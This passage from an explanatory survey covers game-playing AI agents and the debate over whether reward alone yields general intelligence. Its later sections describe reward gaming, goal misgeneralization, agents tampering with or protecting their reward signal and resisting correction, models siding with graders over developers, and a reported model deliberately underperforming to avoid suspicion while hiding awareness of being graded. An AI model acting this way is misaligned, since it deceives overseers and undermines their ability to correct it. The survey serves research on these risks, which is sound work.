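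At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, and a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Google DeepMind (2024) announced the combined result as the first by an AI at silver-medal level. Nature Asia reports that Hubert and colleagues acknowledged AlphaProof's limitations on other kinds of difficult problem. In 2025 an advanced version of Gemini reached gold-medal level, using an approach that Hassabis says was inspired by AlphaGo.

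AlphaProof, like AlphaZero, had an exact test of success. Most commercial video games don't provide one to an outside program, so the agents that used pretrained models to play them relied much more on human play.

### SIMA 2

SIMA 2 starts from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Google's model. It takes images of the screen as input and writes keyboard and mouse commands as text, along with its reasoning and its replies to the user. The model first learns to imitate recordings of people playing in seven commercial games and three research environments. The recordings contain no reasoning, so a larger Gemini model added it to a small set of them. The researchers also mixed in Gemini's ordinary training data so that the model would forget less of its earlier training. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for completing tasks that a program can check.

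SIMA 2 completed about twice as many tasks as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to experienced human players, though the time limits, some as short as three seconds, lowered the human scores. Without training on gameplay, Flash-Lite completed only 3.2% of the automatically checked tasks and the larger Gemini Pro 7.0%, so the models' general knowledge was not enough to control a game character well.

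That knowledge seems to matter more in an unfamiliar game. Neither SIMA agent had trained in Minecraft, but SIMA 2 managed 26 of 50 kinds of task there, while SIMA 1 managed two. Gemini's training data probably included a great deal about Minecraft. SIMA 2 also led SIMA 1 by more than ten percentage points in ASKA, a Viking game first released in 2024. But SIMA 2 had an additional stage of reinforcement learning as well as a better starting model, so these tests don't isolate Gemini's contribution.

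People who had never played either game completed about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of the ASKA tasks on their first attempts. The researchers counted only first attempts because players worked out a game's mechanics within two or three tasks.

SIMA 2 can also practise without human recordings. One Gemini model proposes tasks, another scores videos of the attempts from 0 to 100, and the agent trains on the results. On a fixed set of ASKA tasks, its scores rose past 50, the threshold for success. However, Gemini supplied both the rewards and the measure of progress, so part of the gain may come from the agent learning what Gemini scores highly.

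*SIMA 2* reports that game training lowered the model's score by 15% on a test of competition mathematics and by almost 20% on difficult science questions, compared with the original Gemini model. The paper calls this a minor regression.

### Game-TARS and NitroGen

*Game-TARS* (2025) describes an agent from the Chinese company ByteDance that also starts from a pretrained model and uses a keyboard and mouse. It trained on more than 500 billion tokens of text and images, including about 20,000 hours of play. Some of the players described their thoughts aloud, and the agent learned from these recordings to reason only at important moments, which saves time in a fast game.

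Recorded play has an awkward property. In over 90% of steps, the player simply continues the previous action, so a network can predict most steps correctly without learning when to change. Game-TARS therefore gives each step a weight in the training loss of

ω = (1/2)^(k − 1)

where *k* is the number of steps the action has lasted. If a player walks forward for four steps and then jumps, the walking steps count 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and the jump counts 1. In one experiment, this lowered the network's accuracy over all steps from 59% to 47%, but raised its accuracy on changes of action from 12% to 39%. Success in combat tasks rose from 15% to 22%.

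The researchers tested Game-TARS on over 800 Minecraft tasks. The table compares its success rates with the best earlier agent of each kind:

| Minecraft tasks | Best earlier agent | Game-TARS |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring and handling objects | 42.1% | 72.0% |
| Crafting through menus | 36.7% | 55.4% |
| Combat | 31.9% | 66.1% |

Minecraft was in the training data, so these results mainly measure new tasks in a familiar game. Adding 200 billion tokens of data from other games raised success in Minecraft from 42% to 65%, and adding pictures, text and recordings of other computer work raised it to 72%. Each step added both more data and more variety, so it is unclear which mattered more. Game-TARS also played four browser games it had not trained on, which paused while it chose its actions. In two of them, its best of five runs beat the best human beginner.

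NitroGen, from Nvidia and several universities, learned to play video games entirely by imitation and uses no language. Magne and colleagues found online videos in which players display a picture of their controller, with the pressed buttons lit up. A separate network read the buttons with 96% accuracy. This gave the researchers 40,000 hours of labelled play from more than 1,000 games without hiring players. They hid the controller from NitroGen so that it couldn't copy the answers from the screen. NitroGen takes one frame as input and outputs the next 16 actions.

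To test transfer, Magne and colleagues left one game out of NitroGen's pretraining, trained the model further on recordings of that game, and compared it with an identical network trained only on that game. Pretraining raised the completion rate by an average of 10% in relative terms in a top-down dungeon game and 25% in a 3D role-playing game. With only 30 hours of recordings of the 3D game, the gain was 52% in combat and 25% in navigation, but just 5% in tasks that depended on the game's own mechanics. A 52% relative gain would raise a 40% success rate to 61%.

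*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment with a similar outcome, which compared 120 combinations of data volume, data variety and model size. Training on more varied games improved play in related games but had little effect on play in dissimilar ones. Skill with the controls carried over more widely than knowledge of a particular game world.

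### Where specialists still win

Atari allows a direct comparison between the old approach and the new one. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) used 20 games to test pretrained models that accept images. Each model received the rules, a few clips of its recent play and the current frame, then chose up to ten actions, each lasting a tenth of a second. The game paused while the model computed its response, and each run covered 30 seconds of play.

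Specialist agents, each trained with a form of PPO on the one game it played, were available for 16 of the games and ranked first in 14. The general models had only written instructions and a few clips, so the result is weak evidence about which would learn a new game faster. It does show that the general models could not replace a trained specialist, even with unlimited time to think.

Fu and colleagues also asked the models short questions about frames from ten of the games. Each row shows a model's setting with the higher overall accuracy:

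| Model | Seeing objects | Judging motion | Choosing a move |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | 74% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 69% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65% | 72% | 67% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini were clearly weaker at judging motion than at seeing objects. In one game of Breakout, Gemini described the ball as moving down and to the right when it was moving down and to the left, then moved the paddle right five times. More reasoning did not reliably help, perhaps because it could not fix a plan based on the wrong direction. Newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, were not in this test and may do better.

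Language models can also score much lower when a game doesn't pause while they respond. Luo and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 52.1 points across four sets of games when the games paused and 17.6 when they kept running. A much smaller model trained on recorded play scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol with pauses (33.9) but higher without them (29.5). In another test, GPT-6.1 Sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, beat a faster model in five of six types of game with pauses. Without pauses, it averaged 1.5 out of 100, compared with 13.5 for the faster model.

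General models do better when they can write programs instead of pressing buttons. Four agents running on Gemini 4 Argon wrote 2,783 programs to control characters in Minecraft. In a single run, in a random world on the easy setting, they defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent, in about 27 hours. A software library handled the details of movement that SIMA 2 and Game-TARS had to learn.

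ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can discover the rules and goal of an unfamiliar interactive game without written instructions. A specialist trained on one Atari game does not have to discover the goal, because its reward defines success. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, has used it to evaluate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

### EVE Online

In 2026 Google DeepMind announced its next large games project, a research partnership with Fenris Creations, the studio behind EVE Online. This project also lacks a single score to maximise. Thousands of players have shared EVE Online's simulated universe since 2003, trading, forming alliances and fighting wars with lasting consequences.

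Moufarek and Bolton want to study how agents there can learn new skills without losing old ones, remember over long periods, plan over weeks to years, and deal with many other agents who may cooperate or compete. A StarCraft II match requires little of this, and NitroGen, which sees one frame at a time, could do none of it.

The research begins in an offline copy of EVE Online. It then moves to EVE Frontier, a related game with programmable structures, to study how people and agents share a world. DeepMind says it will consider bringing agents into the live EVE Online only when their abilities are mature. So far the partnership has given players a help system that uses Gemini to pass on experienced players' answers to beginners.

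## The dispute over reward as a path to general intelligence, from 2021

The move to language models did not settle whether reward alone could produce general intelligence. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, still thinks it could. The dispute mixes three claims that a person can accept or doubt separately: that a reward can express any goal, that an agent good enough at maximising reward would become generally intelligent, and that people can build such an agent in practice and keep it safe.

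### Can a reward express any goal?

According to the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton popularised, every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel and colleagues tested this for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. They proved that such rewards cannot express some tasks.

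Suppose a robot alternates between two rooms and turns left or right in each. Its owner wants it to turn one way in the first room and the other way in the second, and doesn't care which is which. For "left, right" to beat "left, left", a right turn in the second room must earn more than a left turn. For "right, left" to beat "right, right", a left turn in the second room must earn more. No reward based only on the room and the turn can do both. But if the state also includes the robot's last turn, a reward of 1 for changing direction is enough. The result therefore depends as much on what the state leaves out as on reward.

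In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out the exact conditions under which a reward can represent a person's preferences. The preferences must satisfy the four standard axioms of expected-utility theory and a fifth condition about delay. One of the axioms rules out absolute priorities, such as a factory owner's refusal to accept any increase in the risk of a fatal accident, however small, for any amount of output. If the reward subtracts a million points per death, an agent will accept an extra one-in-a-million risk for anything worth more than one point, and a larger penalty only raises that threshold.

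Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* (artificial general intelligence), responded to this kind of problem by arguing for several rewards instead of one. An agent could receive separate numbers for output and safety, then follow a rule such as maximising output only among actions that meet a safety limit. Silver and his co-authors had pointed out that a single number can already represent a weighted combination of objectives. The journal version, *Scalar reward is not enough*, also objects that a single reward would be too dangerous even if it did produce intelligence.

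### "Reward is enough"

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward, which is a different claim from the reward hypothesis. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness, for example, would need to recognise dirty dishes, handle them, remember where they go, predict mess from conversation and persuade children to make less of it.

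"Reward is Enough" argued that the choice of reward hardly matters in a rich enough world. An agent that earns 1 point for each round pebble it collects might have to learn about tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and eventually set up a company. The paper's main evidence was AlphaZero, which was rewarded only for the result of a game but learned openings, tactics and endgames. The paper conjectured that agents learning by trial and error would acquire general intelligence in the same way, but gave no guarantee about how much experience this would take.

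TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless", because the examples offered for it only show that known abilities are consistent with it. This is a fair criticism of the general hypothesis. Any useful ability serves some reward, so it is hard to imagine an observation that would count against the hypothesis.

The conjecture about learning agents is easier to test, and so far the evidence for it is limited. Each trained AlphaZero plays only one board game. The Adaptive Agent handled new tasks in XLand but failed at one that needed a skill almost absent from its training. Silver and colleagues could reply that none of these worlds was rich enough. That may be true, but nobody has a simulator as rich as the real world, and an agent in the real world cannot play millions of games a day.

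Silver and colleagues also argued that imitation cannot be enough, since recordings of squirrels collecting nuts are unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. Language models have learned far more general skills from human text than game-playing agents learned from reward, which weakens the case for starting with reward. But this doesn't refute the hypothesis, which allows an agent to learn from people whenever doing so helps it get more reward. And as Dharna and colleagues note, after language models learn from text, developers use reinforcement learning to teach them skills such as mathematics and programming.

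### Reward gaming

Even if reward could produce intelligence, somebody would have to choose the reward. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, using the game's score as the reward because they assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent found a lagoon where it could keep circling and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored 20% more than human players on average.

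Dharna and colleagues collected this case and 25 others, many of them from the researchers involved. Mikayel Samvelyan described agents that fought small battles in StarCraft II and earned reward for damaging enemy units or their shields. Because Protoss shields regenerate, the agents learned to let a unit's shield recover and damage it again instead of killing the unit. Killing a unit with 100 health points and a 50-point shield earns 150 points, but wearing down the shield ten more times first earns another 500. After the designers closed this loophole, the agents found ways to break the simulator.

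The PAIRED researchers reported a problem with training several agents together. In a robotics experiment, the adversary could change the resistance of a robot's joints during an attempt. It apparently learned to tell the two agents apart and made the task harder for the protagonist and easier for the antagonist. This widened the gap between their returns, but the gap no longer measured how much the protagonist had left to learn.

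Asking people to judge the behaviour does not always help. In another experiment, researchers used people's choices between short video clips to train a simulated robot hand to grasp objects. The hand instead learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only looked as if it was grasping. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

These cases show that reward gaming happens with game scores, hand-written rewards, rewards based on other agents, and human judgement. They don't show how often it happens, because they were collected for being memorable. In each case, researchers could see what was wrong and try to correct it. That would be harder if the agent's work were too complicated for people to check.

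### CoinRun: the right reward and the wrong goal

A correct reward can still produce an agent with the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, one of the Procgen games. The agent starts at the left of a generated level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward.

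In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers trained an agent with PPO, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. It had kept its skills but used them for a different goal, whereas an agent that couldn't cope with the new levels would have died or got stuck.

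On every training level, "get the coin" and "go right" lead to the same reward, so the reward favours neither. Going right is probably easier to learn, since the agent doesn't need to recognise a coin.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so a test needs a baseline. In a later repetition, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at staying alive.

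Langosco and colleagues also examined the actor and the critic separately. The critic gave high values to the end of a level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic gave the highest value to the position just before the wall, but the actor ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. The actor had learned to move right, even when that took it past the position the critic valued most.

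Other games produced similar failures. In one maze game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which required a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. When the researchers put it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Another agent learned to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Neither choice is clearly correct, because its training gave no way to tell whether colour or shape mattered.

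More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins at varying positions in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. The researchers knew which coincidence to remove, but in a complicated task, designers may not notice that two goals have always gone together until the agent meets a situation where they differ.

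In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) look for rules that would predict such failures. They compared more than 100 sequences of training tasks and tested the agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Their results suggest that the most noticeable features of the training environments are an important influence on what agents later pursue.

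### Would an agent pursue the reward itself?

The CoinRun agent pursued something simpler than the coin. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne worried about an agent that pursues the reward signal itself. They imagined a box that displays how well the world is going as a number between 0 and 1, and a camera that reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward.

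The agent could explain its past rewards as either the number on the box or the number the camera reads. Both explanations fit all its experience. To find out which is right, the agent can hold a piece of paper marked "1" in front of the camera. If the reward rises to 1, the agent has learned that it can get the maximum reward without improving the world. It would then have a reason to stop people from removing the paper, and to use ever more resources to make sure they never could.

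The argument assumes that the agent plans at least as well as a person, is uncertain about where its reward comes from, would lose little by running the experiment, and can overcome people's attempts to stop it. The most important assumption is that it chooses its actions by predicting their rewards.

Alex Turner challenged that last assumption in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). In policy-gradient training, reward changes the network's weights so that some actions become more likely. The network need not predict reward, want it or have any concept of it. If an agent has never covered the camera, training has never reinforced doing so. On this view, reward shapes an agent's goals, but those goals may have nothing to do with reward.

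The CoinRun result supports Turner's argument, since the agent ran past the coin, the only thing that earned any reward. MuZero, however, explicitly predicts rewards and searches for actions that lead to them, so it is closer to the agent that Cohen and colleagues had in mind, although its model covers only a game. Turner's argument also does not rule out that a network could learn to take reward into account when choosing actions because doing so earns more of it, and experiments are needed to find out whether this happens.

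### Reward-seeking in language models

Language models make such experiments possible because their training data includes descriptions of how developers train them. During training, a program called a grader often scores a model's output. A model aimed at a high score from the grader and one aimed at what its developers want behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right things.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model follows its developers or its grader by changing its beliefs about what each prefers. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. A second copy was trained on documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies were then given a coding task that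 they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The first copy should keep the promise more often if the model follows its developers, and the second should if it follows the grader.

The researchers tested versions saved early and late in a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, in about 300 attempts:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
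|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Both versions leaned towards the grader, the late one far more strongly. But the late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the experiment did not make it less honest. The experiment showed that the model became honest when it believed the grader would reward honesty.

Results were similar on harmless questions of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, o3 increasingly sided with the grader against users or OpenAI's leaders as training went on. The results changed much less when the documents set two other authorities against each other. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

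The o3 versions had received no safety training, so these figures do not describe the model that the public used. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always produce reward-seeking, but the negative result doesn't refute the original one, because the two models differ in many ways, including their training tasks and probably the amount of reinforcement learning.

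Several researchers are trying to predict when it will. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the spread of a trait to how strongly it correlates with success. Suppose a model answers correctly half the time, and mentions the grader in half of its correct answers and a quarter of its wrong ones, or 37.5% of all answers. If training raises the share of correct answers to 90% and changes nothing else, the model will mention the grader in 47.5% of its answers, even though mentioning it earned no reward. In a small simulation, traits rose or fell as the equation predicted. A trait that never appeared could not spread, which agrees with Turner's point about the camera.

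Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. According to a hypothesis in *Physics of RL*, variety in the training tasks may be one such pressure. If a model trains on 1,000 kinds of task, a trick for one kind helps in a thousandth of its training, while working out what the grader rewards may help in all of it. In the toy mathematical model behind this hypothesis, enough variety lets reward-seeking prevail even if it is very rare at first.

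If the hypothesis is right, varied training involves a difficult trade-off, because it fixes the CoinRun failure but may also encourage reward-seeking. Moving the coin during training distinguishes an agent that has learned to go right from one that has learned to get the coin, but an agent that seeks whatever earns reward would also go to the coin wherever it was placed. Training could favour other motives in the same way, though Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* notes that it is far from certain that any of these motives, including reward-seeking, will arise.

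### The era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton renewed the case for reward after language models had become dominant. They argued that human data was approaching its limits in fields such as mathematics and science, and called for agents that learn continuously for months or years from rewards based on the effects of their actions. For example, if an expert scores cake recipes by reading them, an agent can learn only to satisfy the expert, whereas scores from people who eat the cakes let it discover recipes the expert would have rejected.

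People would still set the goals. A user might ask for help getting fit, and a neural network would turn the request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and exercise. The user's feedback would then adjust the network.

Silver and Sutton acknowledged that such agents would act for long periods with fewer chances for people to intervene, and that their reasoning might be harder to understand. They also suggested three reasons for optimism. An agent that keeps learning could notice that people are unhappy and change its behaviour. People could correct a bad reward gradually, so that an agent told to make paperclips would get a different reward long before it used up the world's resources. Finally, physical experiments such as drug trials take time, which would slow the pace of change.

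Steven Byrnes replied in *"The Era of Experience" Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem* (2025) that these proposals do not solve the problem. An agent that maximises a user's approval may learn to deceive or pressure the user, and one that maximises a fitness tracker's readings may tamper with the tracker. Gradual correction works only if the agent allows it, and an agent that cares about its current reward has a reason to resist a new one. Byrnes thinks a safe reward would need something like the social instincts that make most people care about one another, which nobody yet knows how to program.

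The earlier evidence supports both sides. The boat-race designers noticed the problem and could change the reward, which is how Silver and Sutton expect correction to work. But the robot hand fooled the people whose feedback was supposed to correct it, even though it had no understanding of deception. Turner's argument weakens Byrnes's case somewhat, because an agent trained on approval may come to pursue something other than approval. That goal could be equally undesirable, though, as the CoinRun agent's was. Silver and Sutton's proposal would work best for agents whose mistakes are visible and slow, and they gave no method for agents that can hide their mistakes.

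### Reward first or text first

An agent that starts from random weights learns what people want only through its reward. A language model has already learned from text what a clean kitchen is, and that hiding dirty plates under the table doesn't make it clean. It also does much of its reasoning in words that people can read. Developers can penalise it for drifting too far from human behaviour, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar. Being limited to known human behaviour can be an advantage for safety, though Silver and colleagues regard it as a weakness of imitation.

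However, models also learn about graders, tests and oversight from text. The CoinRun agent had no concept of a grader, so it could not have tried to please one. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained access to a task's correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Readable reasoning is also an incomplete safeguard. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of being graded, although the model never mentioned this. Dharna and colleagues conclude that pretrained models have not removed the old failures and can make them worse.

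If an agent trained on reward alone became generally intelligent, ignorance would probably no longer keep it safe. Silver and colleagues' pebble collector has to understand people well enough to persuade them, and could by then also understand who controls its reward. It would have learned this without first learning to act as people do. For equally capable systems, starting training with text therefore looks safer, but the advantage may shrink as developers add more reinforcement learning. Nobody has built a general agent from reward alone, so this comparison rests on argument and on much narrower systems.

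### Two new bets on experience

Silver left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 to pursue learning from experience. Investors take the idea seriously, but their funding is not evidence that it will work.

Sutton's Oak Lab shares its name with OaK ("Options and Knowledge"), an agent design he presented in 2025. An option is a learned way of acting that continues until some condition holds, such as walking until the agent reaches a door. An OaK agent would set its own subgoals, learn an option for reaching each one, learn to predict what each option leads to, and use those predictions to plan. It would do this throughout its life, with no separate training period and no built-in knowledge of the world. Sutton acknowledged that the design needs neural networks that can keep learning reliably. Current networks tend to lose that ability,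 which is the problem BBF's resets counter.
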